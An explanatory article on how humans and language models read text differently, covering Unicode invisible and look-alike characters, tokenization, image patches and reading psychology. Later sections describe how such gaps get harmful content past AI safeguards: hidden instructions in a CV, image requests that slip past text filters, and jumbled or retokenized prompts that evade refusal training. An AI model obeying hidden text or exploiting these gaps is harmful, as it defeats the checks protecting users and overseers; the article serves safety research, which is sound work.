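# How differences between human and machine reading are used to get past AI safeguards

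## What do a person and a model each read when given the same text?

People read text as shapes on a page or screen. Language models, the AI programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in numbers that software derives from stored characters or from patches of an image. The two readings usually agree. A reading gap occurs when a person and a machine, or two machines, take different content from the same text. These gaps matter for AI safety because every safeguard against harmful text has to read the text first. If the safeguard's reading differs from that of the model or person it protects, harmful material can get through.

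*Invisible text via Unicode tag characters*, an October 2024 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, gives a harmless example. It links to a small text file that a browser normally displays as a pair of square brackets with nothing between them. A short program that lists the file's stored characters found twelve more between the brackets, spelling "Language Log". These are tag characters, a part of Unicode (the international standard for encoding text) that is normally invisible on screen. The post quotes the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who reported that language models interpret such characters even though users never notice them.

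### The person's route

Computers store text as a sequence of bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. To display the text, software first turns the bytes into code points, the numbers that Unicode assigns to characters. The code point for a lowercase Latin "a" is 97, which programmers write in base 16 as U+0061. Unicode has 1,114,112 available code points, according to *General Structure*, a chapter of the Unicode Consortium's standard. In *Words and Tokens*, a draft chapter of their textbook on language processing, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) count more than 150,000 characters that already have code points.

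Almost the whole web uses an encoding called UTF-8 to write code points as bytes. It uses one byte for each letter of the English alphabet, two for most other characters of European, Middle Eastern and African scripts, three for most Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters, and four for emoji and rare characters. If a file's encoding isn't specified, software has to guess it. Several of Language Log's readers saw accented letters and boxes where others saw empty brackets. One commenter explained that their machines had guessed an older encoding and turned the same bytes into different characters.

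A person reading a screen sees only an image that software has rendered from code points. A code point has no shape, so a font supplies one, called a glyph. The software chooses the glyphs, joins some of them and arranges them in lines. The Unicode Consortium describes the mapping from characters to glyphs as arbitrary. One font may draw "fi" as two glyphs and another as a single joined one, and the italic form of the Cyrillic letter п customarily looks different in Russia and in Serbia. Rendering can also change the order of the text. Memory holds text roughly in the order someone typed it, but Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left on the screen, so the software has to rearrange a line that mixes Hebrew with English.

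Unicode encodes characters and leaves their shapes to fonts, so different characters can look the same. Most fonts show little or no difference between the Latin o, the Cyrillic o and the Greek omicron. The Unicode Consortium encoded them separately because they belong to three scripts and because many older encodings already distinguished them. Characters that look alike but have different code points are called homoglyphs. Unicode also includes format characters, which are invisible but affect the characters around them, for example by setting the direction of text in a line that mixes left-to-right and right-to-left scripts. Invisible characters remain in the stored text even when readers can't notice them.

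### The model's routes

A language model given the same text receives the characters but not their visual shapes. A program called a tokenizer uses a fixed list of common character sequences to split the text into tokens, which are often whole words. The model converts each token's ID number into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that reflects how people use the token. In *From Tokens To Agents*, an introduction for researchers, Barolo (2026) gives the hypothetical IDs 5847 for "cat", 8392 for "dog" and 3021 for "democracy". The IDs carry no meaning, but the vector for "cat" is close to the one for "dog" and far from the one for "democracy".

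A language model receives text as tokens, not as individual letters. Barolo says this is why models, until recently, miscounted the r's in "strawberry". Changes that a person barely notices can also alter the tokens. Jurafsky and Martin report that the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o keeps "anyhow" whole in the middle of a sentence but splits it into "Any" and "how" when it is capitalized at the start of one.

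Type size, colour and position on the page are all lost on this route, so a line in white on a white background reaches the model in the same form as the headline, provided that the software that extracts the text includes it. As the model processes a sentence, it keeps revising each token's first vector based on the tokens around it, so "bank" has one representation beside "river" and another beside "money". Context can therefore make up for some damage to a word.

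Vision-language models accept images as well as text, so they can also read text from a rendered picture, as a person does. Software divides the image into a grid, and the model takes in each square as a unit comparable to a token. OpenAI's *Images and vision* gives squares of 32 by 32 pixels for some of the company's models, and Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives 28 by 28 for Claude. The squares are placed without regard to where letters begin or end. Large images are shrunk first, so small print loses detail. In Anthropic's example, a scanned A4 page of 1075 by 1520 pixels is reduced to 924 by 1307 on the standard setting. *Rate-Utility Frontiers for Language Encodings* (2026), which compares tokens, bytes and pixels as carriers of the same sentences, notes that turning text into a picture removes the symbolic units and adds surface detail such as spacing and the shape of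 glyphs.

How a document reaches the model depends on the product and sometimes on the file's length. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *PDF support*, the system turns each page of a PDF into an image, extracts the page's text and gives Claude both. Anthropic's help page for users, *What kinds of documents can I upload to Claude*, states that Claude analyses text and visual elements in PDFs of up to 100 pages, but only text in those of 101 to 1,000 pages. Under that rule, a chart on page 40 would reach the model from a 90-page file but not from a 110-page one, and the user could not tell this from the page itself.

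### One word in four versions

Four versions of the word "paper" illustrate the differences. The first is typed normally. The second has the Cyrillic letter а in place of the Latin a. The third has a zero-width space, an invisible character that marks where a line may break, after the second letter. The fourth is a picture of the word.

| Version | Code points | Bytes in UTF-8 | What a person sees | What a model receives as text |
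|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5 | 5 | paper | Usually one token |
| With Cyrillic а | 5 | 6 | paper | Different tokens, usually several |
| With a zero-width space | 6 | 8 | paper | Different tokens, usually several |
| As a picture | None | None | paper | Nothing |

UTF-8 determines the byte counts. Each Latin letter takes one byte. The Cyrillic а (U+0430) takes two, so the five letters take six bytes in total. The zero-width space (U+200B) takes three, so adding it to the original five letters gives six code points and eight bytes.

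A person reads "paper" every time, and the typed versions look identical in most fonts. A program that searches for the exact sequence of five Latin letters finds only the plain version. A language model receives a different sequence of tokens for each of the three versions. Jurafsky and Martin observe that most English words have their own token. But the token for "paper" cannot match a string with other bytes in the middle, so the tokenizer has to use other pieces, which vary from one tokenizer to the next. Whether the model still treats those pieces as the word "paper" depends on its training and on the rest of the sentence.

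The picture holds no characters, so a model that accepts only text receives nothing of it. A vision-language model receives patches. For a picture 200 pixels wide and 60 high, Anthropic's rule divides each side by 28 and rounds up:

⌈200 / 28⌉ × ⌈60 / 28⌉ = 8 × 3 = 24 patches.

With OpenAI's 32-pixel squares, the image becomes 7 × 2 = 14 patches. Screenshots of the typed versions, at the same size and in the same font, would produce nearly the same patches. Rendering removes the differences between code points, so a model working from a screenshot, much like a person, receives the shapes but not the stored characters.

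### Safeguards and their readers

Developers protect AI systems in several ways at once. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. A filter is a separate program or model that checks text before or after the main model handles it. In a human check, a person reads the material, such as a moderator or a user who looks over a page before giving it to a chatbot. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, a news article on the International AI Safety Report, describes developers combining refusal training with filters on a released model's inputs and outputs. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) calls this strategy defence-in-depth, which is meant to limit the harm when any one safeguard fails.

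These safeguards receive the same text in different forms. Refusal training can act only on the tokens the model receives and, in a vision-language model, on image patches. A simple filter compares characters with a list of forbidden words. A filter that is itself a language model has its own tokenizer, which may split the text differently from the main model's, and it may not accept images. A human reviewer reads the rendered glyphs. Defence-in-depth depends on one layer catching what another misses, which is least likely when some layers never receive the content.

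The attacker's position matters too. Willison (2024), the software developer who named prompt injection, objected that people kept confusing it with jailbreaking, in which a user tries to subvert the safety filters built into a model. Prompt injection targets an application, and works by joining untrusted input to a trusted prompt that the application's developer wrote. Willison holds that an attack without this joining is not prompt injection. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* preserves his wording.

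David C's December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, describes a typical case in which a recruiter uses a language model to score CVs. An applicant adds hidden text telling the system to approve the CV, and the model treats the text as an instruction. The article calls this indirect prompt injection because the attacker has no direct access to the system. It works because a model only predicts the next token and makes no inherent distinction between data and instructions.

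In the CV case, the applicant benefits from hidden text because the recruiter, who is the human check, cannot see it. A user who wants to get past a model's refusals wrote the request and has no human reader to deceive, so making the text invisible does not help in itself. The user gains only if a filter misses text that the model can interpret, or if the model can interpret a form of text that its refusal training did not cover.

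### Four kinds of reading gap

- The model reads what the person cannot see, as with the characters between Language Log's brackets. Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, put harmless trivia questions with invisible additions to five models and found that they almost never followed the hidden text unaided, though most did so far more often when they had both a tool for running code and a hint about what was there.

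- The person reads what the model cannot, as with large letters that someone has drawn out of rows of typed characters. In *Perceptual Gaps* (2026), GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all scored 0% on such drawings when they received them as text. Developers have since released newer models. The paper's authors suspect that a single stream of tokens makes it hard for a model to work out how the rows line up, while people look past the individual characters to the larger shape.

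- Both read, but they take different content. A person takes "paper" with a Cyrillic а for an ordinary English word, and a model receives an unusual string. A document can go further and show one sentence on the page while its text layer, the characters stored in the file, holds another.

- A filter and the model it protects disagree. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, found that filters built only for text blocked none of a set of harmful requests that arrived as images, although they had blocked most or all of the same requests as text; a filter that also accepts images blocked nearly all of them in both forms. The model behind the filter often refused by itself, so a count of the whole system's refusals could look reassuring while the filter contributed nothing.

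## Why can people read misspelled and distorted words?

People can read misspelled and distorted words because they combine several kinds of evidence: the letters, their rough order, the words they already know and the meaning of the sentence. When one kind is poor, the others often make up for it. To measure how well this works, psychologists have altered text in controlled ways and timed readers.

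### What the eye takes in

In *How many words do we read per minute?*, Brysbaert (2019) combined 190 studies covering 18,573 participants. He estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute and fiction at 260. The longer words in non-fiction can account for the difference.

A reader's eyes jump along the line about four times a second and take in text during the pauses, which psychologists call fixations. During each fixation, the reader identifies words in only a small region. Lee, Pagan and colleagues (2024) put it at three or four letters to the left of the point of gaze and six or seven to the right in alphabetic languages read from left to right.

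The main limit on this region is crowding, which *The uncrowded window of object recognition* (Pelli and Tillman, 2008) describes as a failure to keep neighbouring objects apart. The brain first detects simple features, such as strokes, and then combines them into letters. Away from the point of gaze, it combines features over too wide an area, so the strokes of several letters run together. The viewer can tell that something is there but cannot identify the letters, count them or say where each one is.

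Crowding depends on the spacing of letters, not their size. In 1970 Herman Bouma observed that people can identify a small letter only if its neighbours are at least a certain distance away, roughly half the distance from the letter to the point of gaze. In evenly spaced text, neighbours one place away are therefore far enough from a letter two places from the point of gaze, but too close to a letter four places out, which needs them to be two places away. By this rule a reader identifies about five letters in a row at each fixation. But some people who look at the "o" in the middle of "uncrowded" can make out only "row", while many can read all nine letters. Crowding affects the letters at the ends of a word much less than those inside it.

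Outside this window, text can change without the reader noticing. Pelli and Tillman show this with a passage that is normal inside a circle and has the wrong letters everywhere else. A person looking at the centre of the circle cannot see that the letters outside it are wrong.

### Why a letter is easier to see inside a word

Since the 1880s, psychologists have known that people who glimpse a string of letters report more of them correctly if the letters form a word. For a long time, they could not rule out guessing as the explanation. Someone who saw only "TA_LE" could fill in the B from knowledge of English.

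Reicher in 1969 and Wheeler in 1970 published a design that removed the benefit of guessing. Jordan, Akkaya and colleagues (2024), in *The Reicher-Wheeler paradigm in word recognition research*, explain it with the word TABLE. Participants see the word for perhaps 50 milliseconds, then choose whether the first letter was T or C. Knowing English doesn't help them guess, because TABLE and CABLE are both words. In other trials they see a meaningless string such as TJQPZ, or the letter T alone, and make the same choice. Participants still did better with words, a result called the word superiority effect. When Mezrich repeated the experiment, recognition was 6.1% more accurate for words than for single letters.

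The advantage of words over single letters depends on viewing conditions. McClelland and Rumelhart (1981) report in *An Interactive Activation Model of Context Effects in Letter Perception* that it reverses when the display is faint and a blank field follows it. Starrfelt, Petersen and Vangkilde (2013) found in *Don't words come easy?* that people perceive letters more easily than words when several items appear together. The advantage over meaningless strings is more reliable, but most of it seems to come from familiar spelling patterns, which don't require a real word. Grainger (2024) reports in *Letters, Words, Sentences, and Reading* that people identify the B far better in the made-up word PABLE than in PFBGT, and only slightly better in TABLE than in PABLE.

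McClelland and Rumelhart explained the effect with a model in which people recognize letters and words together. The model has detectors for features, letters and whole words. Strokes on the page activate the letters that contain them, and those letters activate the words that contain them. Active words then send activation back to their own letters and suppress rival words. If the L in "SALT" is smudged, the other three letters activate the detector for SALT, which strengthens the detector for L.

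In the model, each detector adds up the support it gets from consistent neighbours and subtracts the opposition from inconsistent ones. If the net input *n* is positive, it raises the detector's activation *a* by

*n* × (1 − *a*),

where 1 is the maximum, and activation also decays towards a resting level. A net input of 0.4 raises a detector at 0.1 by 0.36 but one at 0.9 by only 0.04. The same support from a known word therefore does the most for letters that the reader saw least clearly.

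McClelland later acknowledged that the model failed to fit some data that earlier models fit easily. It also tolerates misplaced letters less well than human readers do, because it has a separate detector for each letter in each position. An L in second place therefore does not help it recognize a word with an L in third place.

### Jumbled letters and the "Cambridge" email

In September 2003, a message in jumbled spelling spread across the internet. It cited research at Cambridge University and claimed that the order of the letters in a word doesn't matter as long as the first and last are in place, because people read "the wrod as a wlohe". Matt Davis, a language researcher at the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge, had never heard of such research. The idea goes back to Graham Rawlinson's 1976 PhD thesis at the University of Nottingham. In a 1999 letter to *New Scientist*,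 Rawlinson recalled that randomizing the middle letters had little or no effect on skilled readers' understanding, and that one fast reader had noticed only four or five errors on a page.

The email turned a finding about understanding into a claim that letter order is irrelevant. Davis refuted it with sentences that follow the email's rule but take most people effort to read, such as "Big ccunoil tax ineesacrs tihs yaer hvae seezueqd the inmcoes of mnay pneosenirs". The email was easier for several reasons. Words of two or three letters, which include many grammatical words, cannot change under the rule. In one of its sentences, 8 of the 15 words were intact. Many of the swaps involved adjacent letters and kept some of the word's sound. None produced another real word, and the text was predictable.

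In *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, Rayner, White and colleagues (2006) measured how much swapped letters slow reading. Thirty students at the University of Durham read 80 sentences while a device tracked their eyes. The researchers had swapped letters in about 40% of the words. The students read normal sentences at 255 words a minute. Their speed fell to 227 (down 11%) with swaps inside words, 189 (down 26%) with swaps at the ends and 163 (down 36%) with swaps at the beginnings. Swaps made them pause more often and for longer, and swaps at the beginnings also made them go back to earlier text more often. They answered questions about the sentences accurately, although half said they hadn't understood a few of the words.

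These averages understate the difficulty of a single jumbled word because most of the words were normal. If the whole delay occurred on the jumbled words, each inner swap added about 70 milliseconds and each swap at the beginning added about 330, which is longer than a typical fixation.

Replacing letters slows reading more than moving them. Rayner and colleagues compare their results with a 1975 experiment by Rayner and Kaiser, in which some replacements resembled the original letters and others did not. The table gives reading times as multiples of the time for normal text. The two experiments altered text differently, so small differences between their columns mean little.

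| Place in the word | Letters swapped (2006) | Similar letters substituted (1975) | Dissimilar letters substituted (1975) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning | rpoblem: 1.6 | qroblem: 2.5 | fyoblem: 4 |
| Middle | probelm: 1.1 | pncblem: 2 | prkylem: 3 |
| End | problme: 1.3 | problnc: 2 | problky: 3 |

Readers use the identity of the letters. "Probelm" is easier to read than "pncblem", but the two would be about equally easy if context and the outline of the word were enough.

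### Letters, word shapes and context

Evidence also goes against the email's other claim, that people read words as wholes. Davis describes a 2003 experiment in which Pelli, Farell and Moore showed people words in visual noise, like the picture on a badly tuned television. An ideal reader could have recognized the words by their overall shape, but human readers did only as well as they could have by identifying the letters separately. Even a very common word becomes unreadable when its letters can't be identified.

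That experiment used single words. In ordinary text, readers also have context. In *Parts, Wholes, and Context in Reading*, Pelli and Tillman (2007) measured how much context, word shape and letters each contribute to reading. Eleven people read passages from a murder mystery, one word at a time. Pelli and Tillman removed context by shuffling the words, familiar word shapes by alternating capitals and small letters, and letter information by replacing letters with ones that look the same in peripheral vision. They also tested every combination of these changes.

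People read 401 words a minute when the text was intact. Removing word shape cut this to 339, removing context to 291 and removing letter information to 135. Letters supplied 62% of the reading rate, context 22% and word shape 16%, and each added about the same number of words a minute whether or not the others were available. Eleven readers and one novel are a small sample, but the pattern held for every reader, including one who was also tested on printed pages. It fits the experience of reading a badly damaged text, in which people can get some words from context alone but read slowly.

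### Why letter order is loose

People can read words despite changes in letter order, which is surprising if they recognize words by identifying letters. Much of the evidence comes from priming experiments, in which a string of letters appears too briefly for people to notice and a word follows. *Orthographic codes in visual word recognition* summarizes several. People recognize JUDGE faster after "jugde" than after "jupte", although both strings have the wrong letters in the same two places.

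Grainger describes two kinds of explanation. In one, the brain records each letter's position with some error, so evidence for a B in third place also counts a little as evidence for a B in second or fourth. In the other, which Grainger and Whitney defended in 2004, the brain records which letters come before which others, even if they aren't adjacent. Researchers call these ordered pairs open bigrams. JUDGE has ten: JU, JD, JG, JE, UD, UG, UE, DG, DE and GE. If all ten count equally, "jugde" keeps nine and loses only DG, while "jupte" keeps only JU, JE and UE.

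Counting all letter pairs equally cannot explain why swaps at the beginning make a word so much harder to read, since "ujdge" also keeps nine of the ten ordered pairs in "judge". The outer letters must carry extra weight. One reason is that they are less crowded by neighboring letters, so readers see them more clearly.

Agrawal, Hari and Arun (2020), in *A compositional neural code in high-level visual cortex can explain jumbled word reading*, argue that letter pairs are unnecessary. They first timed people as they searched for one letter among copies of another, and used the results to build ten artificial neurons that respond to letter shapes. The response of a neuron to a two-letter string is a weighted sum:

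response to AB = *w*₁ × (response to A) + *w*₂ × (response to B).

In BA, the two letters swap the weights they had in AB. If the weights are nearly equal, the swap hardly changes the total, whereas replacing a letter brings in a different response. Across 1,176 searches for one pair of letters among copies of another, the model's predictions correlated with people's performance at 0.85. The participants' consistency with one another was 0.90, so the model left little unexplained. The same approach predicted how long people took to reject jumbled strings as non-words. They took longer to reject PENICL than EPNCIL, because PENICL looks more like PENCIL.

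Grainger's strongest evidence for a mechanism specific to letters is that people confuse swapped letters more than swapped digits or symbols. But Agrawal and colleagues found that people tell swapped letter pairs apart faster when the letters are upright than when they are upside down, so familiarity seems to sharpen the sense of order. The dispute remains open, but in both accounts a swap is a smaller change than a substitution. This isn't true of a tokenizer, which can produce an unrelated set of tokens after a single swap.

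### Digits in place of letters

People can also read leet, a style of writing in which digits stand in for letters. It developed largely from attempts to get strings such as "l0tt3ry" past filters. *R34D1NG W0RD5 W1TH NUMB3R5* (Perea, Duñabeitia and Carreiras, 2008) describes a test on Spanish students who had never learned leet. A row of hash marks appeared for half a second, then a prime for 50 milliseconds, and then a target such as MATERIAL. The students pressed a button to say whether the target was a word. None reported noticing a prime.

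In the second of two experiments, with 24 students, the average times were:

| Prime before MATERIAL | Response time |
|---|---|
| The same word | 558 ms |
| Letter-like digits (M4T3R14L) | 563 ms |
| Letter-like symbols | 556 ms |
| Unlike symbols | 581 ms |
| Unlike digits (M6T2R76L) | 599 ms |
| Other letters (MOTURUOL) | 607 ms |

The first three times do not differ reliably. The digit 4 worked as an A because it looks like one, and its numerical value seems to have played no part. In *Processing visual words with numbers*, Lien, Allen and Martin (2014) later found evidence in brain recordings that strings such as T4BL3 also activate a word's meaning.

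Perea and colleagues measured how much an unseen leet string helped people recognize a normal word, so their results don't show that people can read whole sentences of leet at full speed. In Rayner and Kaiser's experiment, even similar-looking substitutes doubled reading time. The kind of substitute may explain part of the discrepancy. The "n" in "pncblem" is a real letter that belongs to other words, so it may activate competing words. The last three rows of the table support this, since wrong letters slowed people more than symbols that resembled no letter in the word.

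### What readers miss

The habits that let people read misspelled words also make them miss the misspellings. Readers asked to find a particular letter in a passage are more likely to overlook it in common grammatical words. Grainger became interested in repeated letters after noticing that he often typed something like "silencne" and saw nothing wrong until his word processor underlined it. In a later experiment, people found it harder to reject "silecnce" as a word, which repeats a letter of "silence", than "silernce", which adds a new one.

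People can also read sentences in which whole words have swapped places. *Transposed-word effects when reading serially* (Mirault, Vandendaele and colleagues, 2022) reports that people asked to judge grammar are slower and less accurate with "the white was cat big", where one swap restores a correct sentence, than with "the white was cat slowly", where no swap does. A moderator reading for meaning is therefore likely to understand a misspelled message that a list of forbidden words would miss, and may not notice the change.

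Faint text is difficult for a different reason: the eye may not pick up enough detail for a reader's knowledge of words to help. *Seeing and Hearing a Word* reports that people need about ten times more contrast to identify short words than the best possible algorithm would. A word can therefore be too faint for a person to see even when the image contains enough information to identify it. The best possible algorithm is a theoretical limit, so this finding does not show that any particular AI model can read such text.

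A careful reader can find a repeated letter or a swapped word, and can darken a faint one, but cannot detect invisible characters or ones that look identical, such as a Cyrillic а in "paper". Readers may also overlook slight differences in shape. Kinoshita, Robidoux and colleagues (2015) explain in *Context-dependent similarity effects in letter recognition* that skilled readers convert the many forms of a letter, across fonts and between capitals and small letters, into one abstract identity. People can therefore read words with a lot of visible damage, but they cannot see differences that the software does not display. A reviewer needs a program that lists the code points to find those differences.

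### Differences between readers

Many of these figures come from university students reading an alphabetic script, and they do not apply equally to everyone. *Flexible letter-position coding in Chinese-English L2 bilinguals* reviews eye-tracking studies in which swapped letters disrupted both adults and children, but the effect appeared earlier in adults as they read a word. Among children, the more skilled readers showed larger effects, so skill does not simply make people more tolerant of errors. Order also matters in Chinese, where characters usually carry meaning. In *The sequence effect*, people made fewer errors with false words formed by swapping the first two characters of a real word than with those formed by swapping the last two.

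The students' results also do not show how well people with dyslexia cope with jumbled text. Screen readers, which speak text aloud, usually work from the stored characters, so crowding and letter shapes do not matter to the people who use them. A Cyrillic а that a sighted reader would mistake for a Latin a may change what the program pronounces, and the program may not read out a picture of a word unless someone has written a description or the software can recognize text in images.

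## How do language models read characters, and where does safety training miss?

Language models receive tokens rather than letters, but they can understand many misspellings, and words split in ways that never occurred in their training. Their training to refuse harmful requests carries over to such text less well than their ability to understand it.

### How a tokenizer builds its list

Most current models split text using a method called byte-pair encoding, which *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes. A program splits a large body of text into bytes, which become the first tokens on its list. It joins the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often into a new token and adds that to the list. It repeats this, recounting the pairs each time, until the list is long enough.

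Suppose the whole text consists of "paper" five times, "pan" four times, "her" twice and "per" once. Each letter is one byte. The pair "pa" occurs nine times, five in "paper" and four in "pan", so the program joins it first.

| Step | Most frequent pair | Occurrences | "paper" after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | p, a, p, e, r |
| 1 | p + a | 9 | pa, p, e, r |
| 2 | e + r | 8 | pa, p, er |
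| 3 | p + er | 6 | pa, per |
| 4 | pa + per | 5 | paper |

To tokenize new text, the program splits it into bytes and applies the same joins in the same order. Lowercase "paper" therefore always becomes one token. If someone types "papre", only the first join applies, leaving four tokens: "pa", "p", "r" and "e".

### One word, many cuts

The same list of tokens allows other ways to cut the word. A five-letter word has four gaps between its letters, and each gap either has a cut or doesn't, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possibilities. This is an upper limit, because every piece must be on the tokenizer's list. The short list above allows seven:

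- paper
- pa, per
- pa, p, er
- pa, p, e, r
- p, a, per
- p, a, p, er
- p, a, p, e, r

The tokenizer always splits a given text into the same tokens, and this canonical tokenization is normally the only one used in training. The number of other possible splits grows exponentially with the length of the text, so even a short sentence has a huge number of them.

Zheng and colleagues tested three open models on 20 benchmarks, using text split into tokens in unusual ways, and compared the scores with the models' normal ones. They either cut the text at random into smaller pieces than usual or made every character a separate token.

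| Model | Normal score kept with random cuts | Normal score kept with single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Models that normally scored higher also kept more of their score. Accuracy even improved on some tasks. Llama's accuracy at counting letters rose from 66.5% to 73.5% when each letter was a separate token. Its accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2% when the researchers grouped the digits in threes from the right, as people do when they write large numbers.

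Models seem to treat a word that is split into tokens in an unusual way as a misspelling. When Zheng and colleagues asked Llama to repeat such a word and correct any typos, it produced the right word 92.0% of the time. They then gave it a real misspelling alongside a correctly spelled word with an unusual split, and asked which one was misspelled. It chose correctly 55.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

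This could explain why training to follow instructions makes such a difference. Before that training, a model only continues its input text. One such model, given a question split into single characters, answered with strings like "I aam glade tio hear", as if it were continuing a badly spelled document. After instruction training, models answered fluently, although they still couldn't tell an unusual split from a misspelling.

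*Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (Jain, Day and Can, 2026) compared OLMo-2-7B's internal state after a normally tokenized prompt with its state after the same prompt split into different tokens, over the course of the model's training. As training went on, the difference shrank in every layer examined except the last, where it grew. It never disappeared, so a model can understand an unusually tokenized prompt and still respond to it differently than it would to the normal version.

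### How fragments become a word again

A model passes its tokens through a stack of layers. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 has 32. In each layer, a component called attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. These models process text from left to right, so only the last token of a word can draw on all the others, and the model assembles the word there.

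In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) split ordinary one-token words into two to five pieces, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts". At each layer, they checked which token in the model's vocabulary was closest to the vector of the last piece. By layer 15 of Llama 2, it was the original word in more than 80% of cases. When they introduced typing errors by swapping, deleting or inserting a letter, the share peaked lower, at about 40%. Typing errors are a harder test because they change the letters as well as the tokens.

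The process starts very early. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) compares pairs of split words that share a piece. In Llama 2, "po" and "or" combine well into "poor", but "err" and "or" combine poorly into "error". The researchers copied the second layer's attention output from runs that worked into runs that failed. On average, this moved the failed run 53% of the way towards the other run's word.

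They then used pairs with the same first piece, such as "folder" and "food", both split after "fo". Copying the attention output now made almost no difference, but copying the feed-forward network's output closed 53% of the gap. Attention therefore brings in information about the earlier piece, and the feed-forward network combines that information with the last piece. The same two steps appeared in twelve models from eight families, within the first 6% to 30% of their layers.

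Whether a language model recognizes a split word can depend on where the word is split. Llama 2 handled "ad" and "vanced" almost exactly like "advanced", and predicted continuations such as "technology". After "advance" and "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently because it read the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet".

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, tested whether models actually use the reassembled words. They gave models questions cut into single characters and then removed the part of the internal state that pointed towards each recovered word. If *h* is the state and *w* is the direction for the word, the operation replaces *h* with

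*h* − (*h* · *w*) *w*.

Accuracy fell sharply when researchers began removing words in the early layers but hardly changed when they began in later ones, so the models need the words early on.

Word recovery doesn't explain every difference between models. On one set of science questions, Qwen2.5-7B recovered at most 54% of the normal tokens in any layer and lost only 2.3 points of accuracy, while Llama-3.2-3B recovered 70% and lost 35.8 points.

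### Jumbled letters

Two papers from 2025 examine how models handle words with jumbled inner letters, which people can read, though somewhat more slowly. Both use the popular name for this effect, typoglycemia.

In *Word Form Matters*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters, on 7,556 samples from a set of reading-comprehension texts. Each sample contained a word of at least ten letters that the tokenizer normally keeps whole. They jumbled the word's inner letters, turning "relationship" into "relatinioshp", for instance, and replaced the surrounding words with blanks. They did each at five levels, from none to all, which made 25 combinations.

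They measured the similarity between the model's vector for the normal word and its vector for the last piece of the jumbled one, where 1 means the two point in the same direction. With a quarter of the inner letters jumbled, the similarity was close to 1 by the final layer. With all of them jumbled, it reached only about 0.5. Removing context made almost no difference, even for the most heavily jumbled words. The models also gave more attention to a word's own pieces as the jumbling increased, with or without context.

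Wang and colleagues conclude that people adjust their use of context to the difficulty of the word and models don't. This is plausible because Pelli and Tillman found that context speeds up human reading. But Wang and colleagues didn't test any people, and they assume that people recognize words mainly by shape, which the evidence on human reading contradicts. Their measure also limits how much context can help, because Llama processes text from left to right, so the words after a jumbled word couldn't affect that word's vector. A model might still use those words later to work out what the sentence means.

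The second paper, *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025), suggests why a model might need little context. Some English words become indistinguishable when the order of their inner letters is lost, as "form" and "from" do. The paper found that this happened to only 1,372 of about 1.09 million distinct words in the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts, or about one in 800. The first letter, the last letter and the set of letters between them nearly always identify the word.

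Context can usually settle the remaining cases. Sperduti and Moreo took 2.55 million sentences containing one of these words, blanked out the word and had BERT, an older and smaller language model, choose between the candidates. It was right 96.6% of the time, though it did badly on a few pairs, such as "spectre" and "sceptre". The rest of each sentence was intact, so the result shows how much information the context holds but doesn't show how well BERT reads jumbled text.

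They also trained small versions of BERT from scratch. One trained only on text with each word's inner letters in alphabetical order averaged 0.675 on a set of language tests, compared with 0.712 for one trained on normal text. With four times as much training, the first model reached 0.709. The order of the inner letters therefore carries little of the information these tests require.

### Understanding spreads further than refusal

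These results allow for a failure that Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt called mismatched generalization in 2023, in which a model's abilities extend to unusual inputs but its safety training doesn't. A model learns language from an enormous amount of text, including misspellings, odd formatting and many languages. Developers use far fewer examples to teach it to refuse harmful requests, and most of those examples are written normally.

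Suppose a developer uses requests in ordinary English to train a model not to reveal the endings of novels. If a user asks for an ending in jumbled spelling, the early layers may recover enough of the words for the model to answer. The internal signal that leads to a refusal may still be too weak, because training never connected it to requests in this form. The model couldn't reveal the ending if the request were unintelligible, so the risk comes from spelling that is jumbled enough to avoid a refusal but clear enough for the model to interpret.

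Jumbled text makes it hard to show that this is the cause, because the text has changed too. A cautious developer could argue that a misspelled request is more ambiguous. Changing only the tokenization avoids this problem because the text stays the same.

### Text and tokens as two inputs

Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, treat every prompt as a pair consisting of the text, which is a string of bytes, and the sequence of tokens that represents it. In normal use, the tokenizer determines the tokens from the text. Most attempts to get past a model's refusals change the text and let the tokenizer split it as usual. Retokenization keeps every byte of the text and changes only where it is split into tokens. A filter that checks the characters would not detect this change, because it would receive exactly the same text.

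To exploit this weakness, an attacker must control the token IDs. That is possible with a model they can download and run themselves, or with a developer interface that accepts token IDs. Someone typing into a chatbot can't choose how their text is split into tokens.

To find out how much a single cut matters, Wolf and colleagues used the base version of OLMo-2-7B and 20 harmless sentences. They tried all 526 ways of splitting one token into two and measured how the probability of a fixed continuation changed. They report the change in nats, a unit of surprise. If a model gives a continuation the probability *p*, its surprise in nats is

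−ln *p*,

where ln is the natural logarithm. Each extra nat divides the probability by about 2.72.

The median change in surprise was +0.11 nats, which lowers the probability of the continuation by about 10%. In 39.2% of cases, the split made the continuation more likely. The largest change, +4.02 nats, divides the probability by about 56. It came from splitting "river" into "riv" and "er" in the sentence "The river had carved a deep canyon over". Among the splits that increased surprise, the top tenth accounted for a third of the total increase.

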